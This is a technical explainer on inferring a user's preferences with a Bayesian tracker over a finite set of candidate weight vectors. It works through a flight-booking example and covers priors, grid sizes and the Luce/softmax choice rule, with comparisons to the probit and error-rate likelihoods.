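# Inferring a user's preferences from choices with a finite set of candidates and a Luce choice model

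## What the tracker observes and what it infers

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person values from the choices they make. It arises wherever software recommends things or acts on someone's behalf. For example, a flight-booking assistant can record the few options a traveller is shown and the one they pick, but not the preferences behind the choice. It has to use a series of these choices to predict or recommend the next one, and after five flights its prediction of the sixth should be decent.

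A simple and fully explicit way to infer a user's preferences is to start with a finite list of possible preferences, give each a probability, and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule after every choice. The program that keeps these probabilities is called the tracker. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built one for a simulated flight-booking service and used it as the upper bound when measuring language models. It is a valid upper bound only if users have preferences from the list and choose in the way the tracker assumes. Simulated users meet both conditions by construction, but people may not.

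### Features, weights and utility

A tracker needs options in the form of numbers. Each option o therefore has a feature vector φ(o), with one number for every property that might matter to the user. For flights Qiu and colleagues used departure time, duration, number of stops and cost, each on a scale from 0 to 1. On the user's side stands the preference vector θ, a list of weights, one per feature, saying how much the user values that feature. The utility of an option is the weighted sum of its features:

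U(o) = θ·φ(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + …

A weight can be negative. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced the flight task that Qiu and colleagues later adapted. In the original task, the player in the user's role has eight weights, each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so the player might want an expensive flight or not care about price.

The weighted sum is a strong simplification because it assumes that an hour saved counts the same on a short flight as on a long one, and that no feature changes the value of another. It cannot represent a traveller who pays for speed only when the flight leaves in the morning. The weights also lack natural units, as *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) points out. Doubling all of them does not change the ranking of the options. The ratio between two weights can be interpreted directly, so Arcanjo and colleagues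 prefer to state preferences as trade-offs, such as the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour.

### Three flights and three candidates

Take an assistant whose flights have just two features, cheapness and speed. Both run from 0 to 1 and a higher number is better on both. The assistant considers three preference vectors, with the weight on cheapness written first:

- A = (0.9, 0.1) describes a user who cares almost only about price.
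- B = (0.5, 0.5) describes a user who values the two equally.
- C = (0.1, 0.9) describes a user who cares almost only about speed.

A menu is the set of options the user chooses from in one round. Menu 1 has three flights. F1 = (0.9, 0.2) is cheap and slow, F2 = (0.5, 0.6) is in between on both, and F3 = (0.2, 0.9) is expensive and fast. Under candidate A, the utility of F1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. We compute the other eight utilities the same way.

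| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

A and C rank the flights in opposite orders. Under B all three tie, because the two features of each flight add up to 1.1. These equal sums also mean that the three flights lie on a straight line, with F2 between the others, so no pair of weights makes F2 the single best flight. A weighted sum of these two features therefore cannot express the taste of a traveller who prefers a compromise to either extreme.

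### From a choice to a posterior

Each vector on the assistant's list is a candidate, and the whole list is the candidate set. Every candidate starts with a prior probability, here one third. Until the user makes a first choice, the prior alone determines what the assistant recommends. Researchers on recommender systems call this situation a cold start.

Then the user takes a flight. For each candidate the tracker computes a likelihood, the probability that a user with exactly those weights would have made this choice from this menu. Bayes' rule then says: multiply each candidate's prior by its likelihood, add up the products over all the candidates, and divide each product by that total. The results are the posterior, the candidates' probabilities after the choice. For candidate θₖ, menu M and chosen option o,

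P(θₖ | o, M) = P(o | θₖ, M) · P(θₖ) / Σⱼ P(o | θⱼ, M) · P(θⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole candidate set.

The likelihoods come from a model of how people choose. The usual model is a softmax of the utilities, which makes better options more probable without making any option certain. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a simpler model, in which the user always takes the flight with the highest utility and picks at random among ties. Suppose this user takes F1. The likelihood of that choice is 1 under A, 1/3 under B and 0 under C. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/3, 1/9 and 0, which add up to 4/9. Dividing each product by 4/9 gives a posterior of 3/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 0 for C. The total, 4/9, is the tracker's probability for F1 before the user chose.

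Now suppose the user takes F2 instead. The likelihoods are 0, 1/3 and 0. B's posterior becomes 1, even though the choice had only a one-in-three chance under B, because the rule compares the candidates only with each other. If a price-minded user clicked on F2 by mistake, the tracker would assign a probability of 1 to the wrong candidate.

The posterior becomes the prior for the next round, and the tracker repeats the calculation with a new menu. This cycle is the core of the method in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026). Arcanjo and colleagues state the two assumptions behind it: the user's weights stay the same from task to task, and, given those weights, each choice is independent of the others. The first assumption may well fail for a traveller who flies for work in March and on holiday in July.

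The evidence in each round is the choice together with its menu. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show why with the example of a person who switches a robot off. The robot can learn from this only if its model includes the alternative of leaving it running. The robot's designer has to guess the menu, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. A booking assistant has less need to guess because it draws up the menu itself, but a traveller who also has another airline's site open is choosing from more flights than the assistant knows about.

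### Why the tracker keeps every candidate

A single choice is rarely enough to determine what the user wants. Lin and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks for a JetBlue flight that happens to be expensive. The traveller may like expensive flights, or may dislike high fares but accept this one to fly JetBlue. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) encountered the same ambiguity in dictator games, experiments in which one player picks between two fixed divisions of payoffs and the other has no say. A player may pick the same division out of generosity or guilt, to come out ahead, or because the difference does not matter to them.

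A tracker that stored only its best guess would have to discard such alternatives. After the choice of F1, the best guess in the example is A. An assistant that committed to A would from then on accept a loss of nearly 0.9 in speed for a gain of 0.1 in cheapness, even though the estimated probability that the user values the two equally is one in four. Qiu and colleagues kept a full distribution because the vector that looks most likely now may turn out to be wrong in a later round. Since B keeps a probability of one in four, later choices can still make it the most likely candidate.

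The distribution also matters when the assistant can decide what to show, because a single best guess gives it no way to work out which menu would be informative. According to Arcanjo and colleagues' summary, much of the research on preference elicitation concerns which comparisons to show a user, and one common aim is to pick those that most reduce uncertainty about the user's utilities. Qiu and colleagues note that a choice between two flights that differ only in price gives direct evidence about the weight on price. A choice between flights that differ in every attribute could have several explanations.

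### What "exact" means

Keeping every candidate requires a sum over all of them in the denominator of Bayes' rule. If the weights can take any value on a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral over all possible preference vectors, as in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026). Jeon and colleagues remark that inference over reward functions, the robotics term for utilities, is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or use the single reward function that best fits the data. With a finite set, the denominator is an ordinary sum, as in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), a method for matching users with language models. Exact inference means that the tracker computes every term of that sum, without random sampling or replacing the posterior with a simpler curve. The sum has three terms in the example and 624 in Qiu and colleagues'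 work, which is still very little work for a computer.

The posterior is exact for a user who is known to be on the list of candidates. For anyone else, its quality depends on how well the list approximates them. Stanley and colleagues did the same arithmetic, multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each point of a grid. They rightly call the result an approximation, because they assume that people's motives vary continuously and use the grid to represent that continuum.

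The other limit is the size of the grid. A grid with n values for each of k weights has nᵏ points, so nine values per weight make 6,561 points for four weights and about 387 million for nine. For their larger models, Stanley and colleagues switched to a particle filter, which keeps a weighted sample of points instead of the full grid. They compared the two methods on synthetic data with one to nine parameters, and the correlation between the posteriors was above 0.993 in every case, so a good approximation may lose very little. The exact sum is useful to a builder mainly because it makes problems easier to diagnose. If the posterior looks wrong, the fault must lie in the candidates, the prior, the choice model or the data, since the calculation adds no error beyond rounding.

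### Where the method comes from

The choice model comes from R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. His choice axiom leads to a ratio rule. As Decision Science News describes it, every option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the summed strengths of all the options. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce's own characterisation of the rule requires data from every possible menu, which is more than most surveys and experiments can collect. A builder with data from one user and a few menus has to assume that the rule holds.

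Economists used the idea to make forecasts. Daniel McFadden, who drew on Luce and on earlier work by Thurstone and Marschak, recalls in Access Magazine how he tested it on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, modelled their choices and predicted 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He adds that they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses once BART was running. A choice model can evidently predict well even when some of its estimated preferences are wrong, so good recommendations are weak evidence that a tracker has found the user's true weights.

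McFadden wanted to model the behaviour of a population. Bayesian preference elicitation applies similar models to one person at a time, with a prior over that person's weights and only a few choices to learn from. Robotics researchers arrived at much the same calculation while working on how to tell a machine what to aim for. Jeon and colleagues showed that demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even use of the off switch could all be treated as choices from a menu and used as evidence in Bayes' rule. Lin and colleagues applied reward inference to flight booking, using the user's conversational requests as evidence, and Qiu and colleagues then left out the language and used the choices alone. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) applies the same construction to automated bargaining, where an agent updates a set of hypotheses about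 its opponent's priorities with likelihoods based on Luce's axiom.

Here β measures how rational the human is, as it does in Jeon and colleagues' work. Arcanjo and colleagues follow econometric custom and use β for the preference vector instead.

### What a builder has to decide

Bayes' rule leaves no room for judgement once it has its inputs. The judgement goes into choosing those inputs and into using the result, roughly in this order:

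1. Which preference vectors go into the candidate set, and what prior probability each of them gets.
2. Which choice model turns utilities into likelihoods. The Luce rule is the common answer.
3. How reliably the modelled user picks the option of higher utility. The inverse temperature β sets this, from random choice at 0 to error-free choice at infinity.
4. How the assistant gets from the posterior to a recommendation.
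5. Whether to put a floor under the likelihood, so that one mistaken click cannot rule out the right candidate for good.
6. How to check that the candidate set contains the user's true preference vector, or at least one that predicts nearly the same choices.
7. How to test the tracker, on simulated users whose weights the builder knows and then on people, whose choices do not always agree with the preferences they state.

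## Choosing the candidate preference vectors and their prior

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior by a likelihood, so a candidate with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the user chooses. Leaving a preference vector off the list is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, so choosing the list already fixes part of the prior.

The flight example has three hand-picked candidates. With four or eight features there are too many plausible users to list by hand, so builders usually generate the set with a rule.

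### A few levels per feature

The simplest way to choose the candidates is to allow each weight a few values and take every combination. Qiu and colleagues used the same five levels as Lin and colleagues, from −1 to 1, representing a strong or weak preference for low values of a feature, no preference, and a weak or strong preference for high values. Four features give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. They excluded the vector of four zeros, which represents a user who is indifferent between all flights, leaving 624 candidates.

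This set needs no assumption about what people like, because it includes travellers who prefer late departures as well as those who prefer early ones. The levels also match an ordinary rating question. Qiu and colleagues asked language models to rate a user's preference for price from 1 (strongly prefers cheap flights) to 5 (strongly prefers expensive ones), and each rating corresponds to one level.

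The drawback is that five levels allow very few trade-offs. Two non-zero weights either are equal in size or differ by a factor of two. Candidate A weights cheapness nine times as heavily as speed, and the closest vectors with these levels are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). The section on coverage below discusses whether that is close enough. The set also grows quickly with the number of features. Eight features, the number in Lin and colleagues' original flight task, give 5⁸ − 1 = 390,624 candidates.

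### Weights that sum to one

The builder doesn't need negative weights if every feature can be coded so that more is better, as with cheapness and speed. Only the ratios between the weights affect how a user ranks the options, so the builder can also require the weights to sum to one.

Each vector on such a grid divides k equal units of importance among d features. Each division can be written as a row of k units with d − 1 dividers between the features, so the number of vectors is the number of ways to place the dividers, C(k+d−1, d−1). With steps of one tenth (k = 10), there are 11 vectors for two features (including A, B and C), 286 for four and 19,448 for eight.

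The grid has fewer candidates than the five levels and finer trade-offs, and its weights can be read as percentages of importance. However, it requires knowing the sign of each weight, and the sign for departure time differs between travellers. Allowing both signs for departure time alone raises the number of candidates from 286 to 506, and allowing both for all four features, with absolute values that sum to one, raises it to 2,720.

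### Random draws from a prior

The number of candidates does not have to depend on the number of features. A builder can describe users' preferences with a continuous distribution, draw 1,000 vectors from it and use those as the candidate set. Each draw gets a prior of 1/1,000. More draws already fall where users are more common, so also weighting them by the distribution's density would count the prior twice.

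Random draws work well when the weights of different features are correlated. If travellers who dislike long flights usually dislike stops too, the draws reflect this, while a full grid places many candidates at rare combinations. Drawing each weight from an exponential distribution and then dividing by the total spreads the vectors evenly over all those that sum to one. Drawing each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 before dividing puts too many vectors near equal weights.

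A random sample of 1,000 of the 390,624 vectors has about a 0.26 percent chance of including the user's true vector, so the tracker has to rely on candidates close to it, and an unlucky sample may contain none.

### Lists of types and rankings

A company may already sort its customers into a few types, such as business travellers and families, which can serve as the candidates. A short list is easy to explain, and a few choices can be enough to identify a user's type. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* used five to nine latent objectives in its simulated tests.

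Stanley and colleagues compared many short lists of candidates with grids, although they were studying how people infer preferences. In their experiment, 83 participants predicted the choices of four computer-controlled characters, each with a fixed weight on its own payoff and on another player's. They then tested which candidate set best reproduced the participants' predictions. They tried all 2,300 sets of three candidates and all 12,650 sets of four from a 5 × 5 grid, along with a sample of larger sets. The best of these sets had a loss (lower is better) of about 8,470, compared with 5,811 for a 21 × 21 grid. Using the full 5 × 5 grid gave similar results to the 21 × 21 grid.

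This is good evidence that people do not think in three or four types, but weak evidence against using types in a tracker. A list of exactly the four characters' types, in the right proportions, had the worst loss in the main comparison (17,381), yet hardly any list would be better for a tracker that had to predict those characters. A tracker needs a list that includes someone the user resembles.

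Rankings are useful when the builder expects users to differ mainly in the order of their priorities. With four features, each candidate could have the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a different order, which makes 24 candidates. Eight features with eight different weights would make 40,320. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* notes the same factorial growth in its hypotheses about an opponent and cites approximations published by Hindriks and Tykhonov in 2008. Each of its hypotheses also includes a shape for each issue, which describes how preference varies across that issue's values. For flights, a shape could represent a traveller who likes to leave at noon, which a single weight on departure time cannot represent. Three shapes per feature would turn the 24 rankings into 24 × 3⁴ = 1,944 candidates.

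### The cost of an update

For each candidate, the tracker multiplies every option's features by the candidate's weights, so one update takes about candidates × options × features multiplications. The table assumes menus of three flights.

| Candidate set | Candidates, 4 features | Multiplications | Candidates, 8 features | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels, without the zero vector | 624 | 7,488 | 390,624 | 9,374,976 |
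| Tenths that sum to one | 286 | 3,432 | 19,448 | 466,752 |
| Tenths with either sign | 2,720 | 32,640 | 658,048 | 15,793,152 |
| One vector per ranking | 24 | 288 | 40,320 | 967,680 |
| 1,000 random draws | 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 |

A laptop does even the largest of these updates in a fraction of a second. Storage may become a problem sooner, because 390,624 probabilities take about 3 megabytes per user, and the grid of nine values for each of nine weights takes about 3 gigabytes.

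At that size, a particle filter is the practical choice. It applies Bayes' rule to a weighted sample of points, and many versions then resample, dropping points with little weight and adding more near those with a lot. Resampling lets the filter reach vectors outside the original sample, but the result is no longer an exact posterior over a fixed list.

Stanley and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely after 20 simulated games, with samples of 5 to 95 percent of the grid. They report that the filter was typically faster by several orders of magnitude, but even a 5 percent sample reduces the number of points only twentyfold, which would not explain the whole speedup. With fewer than about a million candidates, a builder has little reason to give up the full sum.

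### Duplicates

Some of the 624 vectors describe the same taste. Qiu and colleagues used a hard likelihood, the rule from the flight example in which the user always takes the flight with the highest utility. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged, so users with the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) make the same choice from every menu, and we cannot distinguish them however many choices we observe.

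The 624 vectors point in 544 distinct directions. Doubling every vector makes all the entries whole numbers from −2 to 2. The non-zero entries then have size 1 or 2, so two different vectors can share a direction only if one is twice the other. The shorter vector of such a pair contains only −1, 0 and 1. There are 3⁴ − 1 = 80 non-zero vectors of this kind, and the double of each is also in the set, so the number of distinct directions is 624 − 80 = 544.

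A uniform prior over the 624 vectors therefore makes some tastes more probable than others. Each of the 80 duplicated directions gets 2/624, and each of the other 464 gets 1/624. Together the 80 get 25.6 percent of the prior, compared with 14.7 percent under an even split over directions. They represent users whose non-zero weights all have the same size, such as someone who cares only about price or someone who cares equally about price and duration. If one duplicated and one single direction both fit all the choices so far, the tracker assigns the duplicated one twice the probability.

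This did no harm in Qiu and colleagues' simulations, because they tested each of the 624 users equally often, which matched the prior. The prior does not match real travellers in this way. A builder who reuses the vectors for them can correct the set by dividing each vector by its length, deleting the repeats and giving each remaining direction a prior of 1/544.

The divisor has to be a measure of the vector's size, such as the sum of the absolute weights or the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). Qiu and colleagues describe dividing each vector by the sum of its weights for an analysis of accuracy across users. Taken literally, this is impossible for the 84 vectors whose weights sum to zero, and it turns (−1, −1, −1, −1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which represents the opposite preferences.

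Under a softmax with a fixed inverse temperature β, the two vectors in each pair are no longer duplicates. The softmax uses β times the utility, so halving a vector has the same effect as halving β. The user's tastes stay the same, but their choices become less reliable. For example, with β = 10, a user with candidate A takes F1 from Menu 1 with probability 0.96, while a user with a vector half as long, (0.45, 0.05), does so with probability 0.79.

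With a softmax, the unnormalised set therefore contains unintended assumptions about reliability. Its shortest vectors have one weight of ±0.5 and a length of 0.5, and its longest have four weights of ±1 and a length of 2. The tracker would treat people who care strongly about many features as more reliable than people who care mildly about one. Normalising removes most of this link between preferences and reliability, and leaves reliability to β. This is possible because the choices identify only the product β × θ, as the section on the inverse temperature explains.

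Making the weights sum to one reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A has a Euclidean length of 0.91 and B has a length of 0.71, so utilities usually differ less under B, and the tracker predicts noisier choices for a user with balanced preferences. Scaling every vector to a Euclidean length of 1 makes the comparison fairer when the features vary independently and by similar amounts.

### What a uniform prior assumes

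The assumptions built into a uniform prior depend on which candidates are listed. With candidates A, B and C and the hard likelihood, the choice of F1 left B with a probability of 1/4. Suppose the uniform prior instead covers all eleven vectors in steps of one tenth. Five of them weight cheapness more heavily than speed, and a user with any of these would choose F1. B, the balanced vector, still has a likelihood of 1/3, and the other five have a likelihood of 0. After the same choice, B's posterior probability is only 1/16.

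Converting the weights into money makes such assumptions easier to check. Suppose the cheapness scale covers a range of 400 euros and the speed scale a range of five hours. Then a user with A would pay about 9 euros to save an hour, a user with B 80 euros and a user with C 720 euros. A uniform prior over the eleven vectors gives a probability of 3/11 to travellers who would pay at least 320 euros per hour, which is a larger share than most airlines would expect among their customers.

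A uniform prior is still reasonable when the builder knows nothing about the users, or when a test draws its users uniformly from the candidate set. CUPID also starts from an uninformative prior, but asks the user for an initial direction, such as wanting a cheap model. The answer to one such question may give as much information about the user's preferences as several choices.

### Priors from earlier users

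A service with records of earlier users can estimate how common each preference is. The standard tool is a hierarchical Bayes model, which jointly estimates each earlier user's preferences and the mean and spread of preferences in the population. According to Arcanjo and colleagues, the earlier users must come from the same population as the new user and must have done a comparable task with compatible attributes.

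The calculation is simple with a finite set. The builder runs the tracker on each earlier user's choices, averages the final posteriors, uses the average as the new prior, and repeats until the prior stops changing. Suppose this gives 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. After a choice of F1, A's posterior under the hard likelihood is then 6/7, compared with 3/4 under the uniform prior.

### Priors from a language model

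A new service has no earlier users to learn from, but its builder can get a prior from a language model trained on a great deal of text about how people travel and shop. If each feature has five preference levels, the builder can ask the model how probable each rating from 1 to 5 is for each feature, then multiply the probabilities across features to get the prior for each candidate vector. Qiu and colleagues used this method and warned that it assumes preferences for different features are independent. The prior from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, favoured cheap, short and early flights. The prior from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, put most of the probability on "no preference" for every feature except the number of stops.

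Arcanjo and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful version, Agentic-Priors, on real choice data. They gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, a description of the task and of one user, and asked for trade-offs such as the amount this person would pay to save an hour. They converted the answers into coefficients for a softmax choice model and scaled these by how much each attribute varied in the data. The prior was a normal distribution centred on these coefficients, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. They compared it with an uninformed prior that had the same spread but was centred on zero.

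The seven datasets covered travel, cars, beer and credit cards, and all but the London trips came from hypothetical survey questions. For each dataset, Arcanjo and colleagues held out 100 users and predicted their choices before seeing any choices from those users. The comparison included AutoElicit, an earlier method that averages many language-model answers into one prior, and a hierarchical Bayes model fitted to all the remaining users. The first four columns of numbers show the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

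| Dataset | Uninformed | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors | Hierarchical Bayes | Worth in surveyed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 10 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 6 |
| Electric cars, US | 48.5 | 41.1 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 38 |
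| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 12 |

The last column gives the survey size at which a hierarchical Bayes model overtakes Agentic-Priors on log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a method assigned to the actual choice. Measured by accuracy, the language model's prior is equivalent to a survey of about six users at most, except on the beer data, where the estimate is 65 users, with an interval from 19 to 432.

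The gains over the uninformed prior, from 5 to 40 percentage points, probably overstate what a builder would gain. The uninformed prior gives equal probability to liking and disliking high prices, and on the two travel datasets it did worse than random guessing. But the prompts to the language model specified which attributes make an option less attractive, for example that time and cost reduce utility. A grid of non-negative weights contains the same information without needing a language model, and the study has no baseline that uses only the signs of the weights. The datasets are also public, so the language model's training data may have included published results about them.

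The advantage shrinks as the number of observed choices grows. On the London, electric-car and beer data, one observed choice closed the gap in accuracy, but not in log-loss. On the Swiss, US car and credit-card data, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained at the last step that all users reached. Details about the individual user added little on most datasets, so a single prior for the whole task may do nearly as well as one per person.

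The language model was much worse at estimating its own uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked it for a plausible range around each trade-off and used these ranges as the spread of the prior. With this prior, log-loss on the Swiss data fell only from 0.883 to 0.842 over six choices, compared with a fall from 0.853 to 0.624 with the fixed standard deviation of 1. They had to widen the stated ranges about sixteenfold before the tracker learned as fast. Asking the model eight times and using the variation between its answers also gave a prior that was too narrow.

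With a finite set of candidates, a builder can take the centre of the prior from the language model and choose the spread separately. Suppose the model's answer is close to 80 euros per hour, which points to B. With priors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for A, B and C, a choice of F1 raises A to 0.6 under the hard likelihood. With priors of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the same choice raises A only to 0.03, and a price-minded traveller would keep getting recommendations suited to B for several more rounds.

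## Turning utilities into choice probabilities with the Luce rule

The tracker has so far used a hard likelihood, under which one careless click on F2 gave candidate B a probability of 1. Real travellers misread prices and care about things the assistant does not record, so the likelihood has to give every option a nonzero probability. The Luce rule does this, and it can be derived in two ways that make different assumptions about the user.

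### From the choice axiom to a ratio

Luce's choice axiom compares a person's choices from a large set of options T with the same person's choices from a smaller menu M that contains some of them. Let P(M | T) be the probability that the choice from T is one of the options in M. For every option x in M, the axiom requires

P(x | T) = P(M | T) · P(x | M)

The probability of choosing F1 from ten flights must equal the probability of narrowing the ten down to Menu 1 and then choosing F1 from Menu 1.

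Dividing both sides by P(M | T) gives P(x | M) = P(x | T) / P(M | T). The denominator is the sum of P(y | T) over the options y in M. If T contains every option that could ever appear, we can call P(x | T) the strength of x and write it v(x). The result is the ratio rule:

P(x | M) = v(x) / Σ v(y), summed over the options y in M

*A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2019) uses these strengths as the preferences in a recommender system. The sum covers only the options on display. In the paper's example of why this matters, a user sees only options 1 and 2, and picks option 1 10 times and option 2 5 times. The paper's model leaves its estimate for option 3 unchanged, while a model that ignores which options were displayed lowers it, even though the user never had the chance to choose option 3.

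The division fails if P(M | T) is zero. As Horan notes in *Extended Luce Rules*, real data almost always include options that nobody chooses, and a growing literature extends the rule to cover them. A softmax avoids the problem because it gives every option a positive probability.

### From strengths to the softmax

The axiom does not determine how strength depends on utility. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their utilities, so that v(x)/v(y) = g(u(x) − u(y)) for some function g. The odds of x over z equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z, so g(a + b) = g(a) · g(b). The only continuous positive functions with this property are exponentials. The strength is therefore exp(βu), where β is the inverse temperature, and the ratio rule becomes the softmax:

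P(o | θ, M) = exp(β θ·φ(o)) / Σ exp(β θ·φ(o′)), summed over the options o′ in M

Adding the same amount to every utility leaves these probabilities unchanged. Using the utilities themselves as strengths would work less well. A user with candidate A would then take F1 from Menu 1 with probability 0.52, but adding 1 to all three utilities would reduce this to 0.40. Negative utilities could also give negative probabilities.

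### Utility plus noise

Economists usually follow McFadden and derive the softmax from a user who always picks the best option, but whose utility is partly hidden from the observer. Option i is worth βu(i) + Gᵢ to this user, where the unseen part Gᵢ is drawn independently for each option from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer right tail. The probability that such a draw is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)).

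Suppose Gᵢ equals t. Option i wins if the noise of every other option j is below t + β(u(i) − u(j)). The draws are independent, so we multiply the probabilities of these events by each other and by the density of Gᵢ at t, then integrate over t. Substituting s = e^(−t) reduces the integrand to exp(−s · Σⱼ exp(β(u(j) − u(i)))), where the sum includes i itself. Integrating over s from 0 to infinity gives 1 / Σⱼ exp(β(u(j) − u(i))), which is the softmax.

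Random utility models assume that people maximise a partly random utility. The logit is the random utility model with Gumbel noise. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), it is the only random utility model in which the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available.

The two derivations make different assumptions about the user. The choice axiom describes only behaviour, so it fits a person who chooses at random in fixed proportions, as long as the odds between any two flights are the same on every menu. The noise derivation assumes that the person maximises utility, and attributes the apparent randomness to passing moods or to features missing from the data. The noise must be independent between options and have the same spread for each. A missing feature can easily break this condition. For example,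 if a traveller dislikes one airline, all its flights lose utility together in every round. The tracker would model this stable dislike as new noise each round and could wrongly infer a preference about price or speed from it.

### Menu 1 at β = 5

Under candidate A, the three flights have utilities of 0.83, 0.51 and 0.27. Multiplying by 5 and taking exponentials gives strengths of 63.4, 12.8 and 3.9, which add up to 80.1. The probability of F1 is 63.4/80.1 = 0.792. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

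| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.792 | 0.160 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.045 | 0.221 | 0.734 |

Each column contains the likelihoods the tracker uses after one choice. A click on F1 is about 18 times as probable under A as under C, which is strong evidence for A over C but leaves C possible. A click on F2 no longer eliminates A or C.

The noise at β = 5 has a standard deviation of 0.26 in units of utility, not much less than the gap of 0.32 between F1 and F2 under A. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives two reference points for a choice between two options. The user picks the worse one with a probability of just over 0.26 if the utilities differ by 1/β (0.2 at β = 5), and less than 0.01 if they differ by 5/β (1 at β = 5). The next section discusses how to choose β.

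Candidate B gives each flight on Menu 1 a probability of one third at any β, because its three utilities are equal. Clicking at random gives the same probabilities, so no number of choices from Menu 1 can distinguish a traveller who values price and speed equally from one who clicks at random. To tell them apart, the builder needs menus on which the flights have different utilities under B.

Çapan and colleagues describe a related limitation. A user who twice picks a over b, b over c and c over a gets the same posterior as a user who splits two choices evenly within each pair, because the likelihood depends only on how often each menu appeared and how often the user chose each option in total.

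### Three other likelihoods

The hard likelihood is the limit of the softmax as β goes to infinity. Two common alternatives to the softmax are a constant error rate, which makes all mistakes equally probable, and the probit, which replaces the Gumbel noise with normal noise. The table compares all four for a user with candidate A on Menu 1. k is the number of options on the menu, q is the number that tie for best, and η, which must be below 1/k, is the probability of choosing each inferior option. The softmax and probit noise both have a standard deviation of 0.26.

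| Likelihood | Probability of option o | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1/q if o is among the best, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant error rate, η = 0.1 | (1 − (k − q)η)/q if o is among the best, otherwise η | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | exp(βu(o)) / Σ exp(βu(o′)) | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Probit, σ = 0.26 | probability that u(o) plus its noise is the largest total | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

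Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that error-free choices reveal only the order of the utilities. In a softmax model, mistakes also give information about the size of the gaps, because how often a user takes F2 instead of F1 depends on the difference between their utilities.

A constant error rate describes accidental selections well but close decisions poorly, because it gives every option other than the best the same probability. Under A, F2 and F3 both have a probability of 0.10, even though F2 is much better. F2 also has a probability of 0.10 under C, so choosing it doesn't help distinguish A from C. Under the softmax, the same choice is slight evidence for C.

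Viappiani and Boutilier note that the hard and softmax likelihoods satisfy Luce's axiom and the constant error rate does not. In Menu 1, under a constant error rate, a user whose preferences match candidate A takes F2 and F3 equally often while F1 is available. If F1 sells out, the user takes F2 nine times as often as F3 because F2 is now the best flight. The section on the likelihood floor covers a model that mixes the softmax with random choice to allow for both slips and close decisions.

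The probit is nearly the same as the softmax on Menu 1, but large mistakes are rarer under it. In a choice between two flights whose utilities differ by 1, the user picks the worse one with probability 0.7 percent under the softmax and 0.3 percent under the probit. The formula for two options is

P(x) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of each option's noise. With three or more options the tracker has to integrate numerically. That is a lot of extra work for almost the same probabilities, so the probit is worth using mainly when the noise of different options is correlated.

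The response model also affects which menus are worth showing. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that under the hard and constant-error models, the best menu to recommend from is also the most useful for learning, measured by how much one answer improves the next recommendation. Under the softmax, such a menu is close to the most useful, and they bounded how far it can fall short. An assistant can therefore learn nearly as well from its ordinary recommendations as from menus chosen for learning.

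### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under the ratio rule, the odds of x over y are v(x)/v(y) on every menu that contains both. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. At β = 5, a user described by candidate A chooses F1 over F2 at odds of about 5 to 1, whether or not F3 is available. The tracker can therefore apply evidence from one menu to another.

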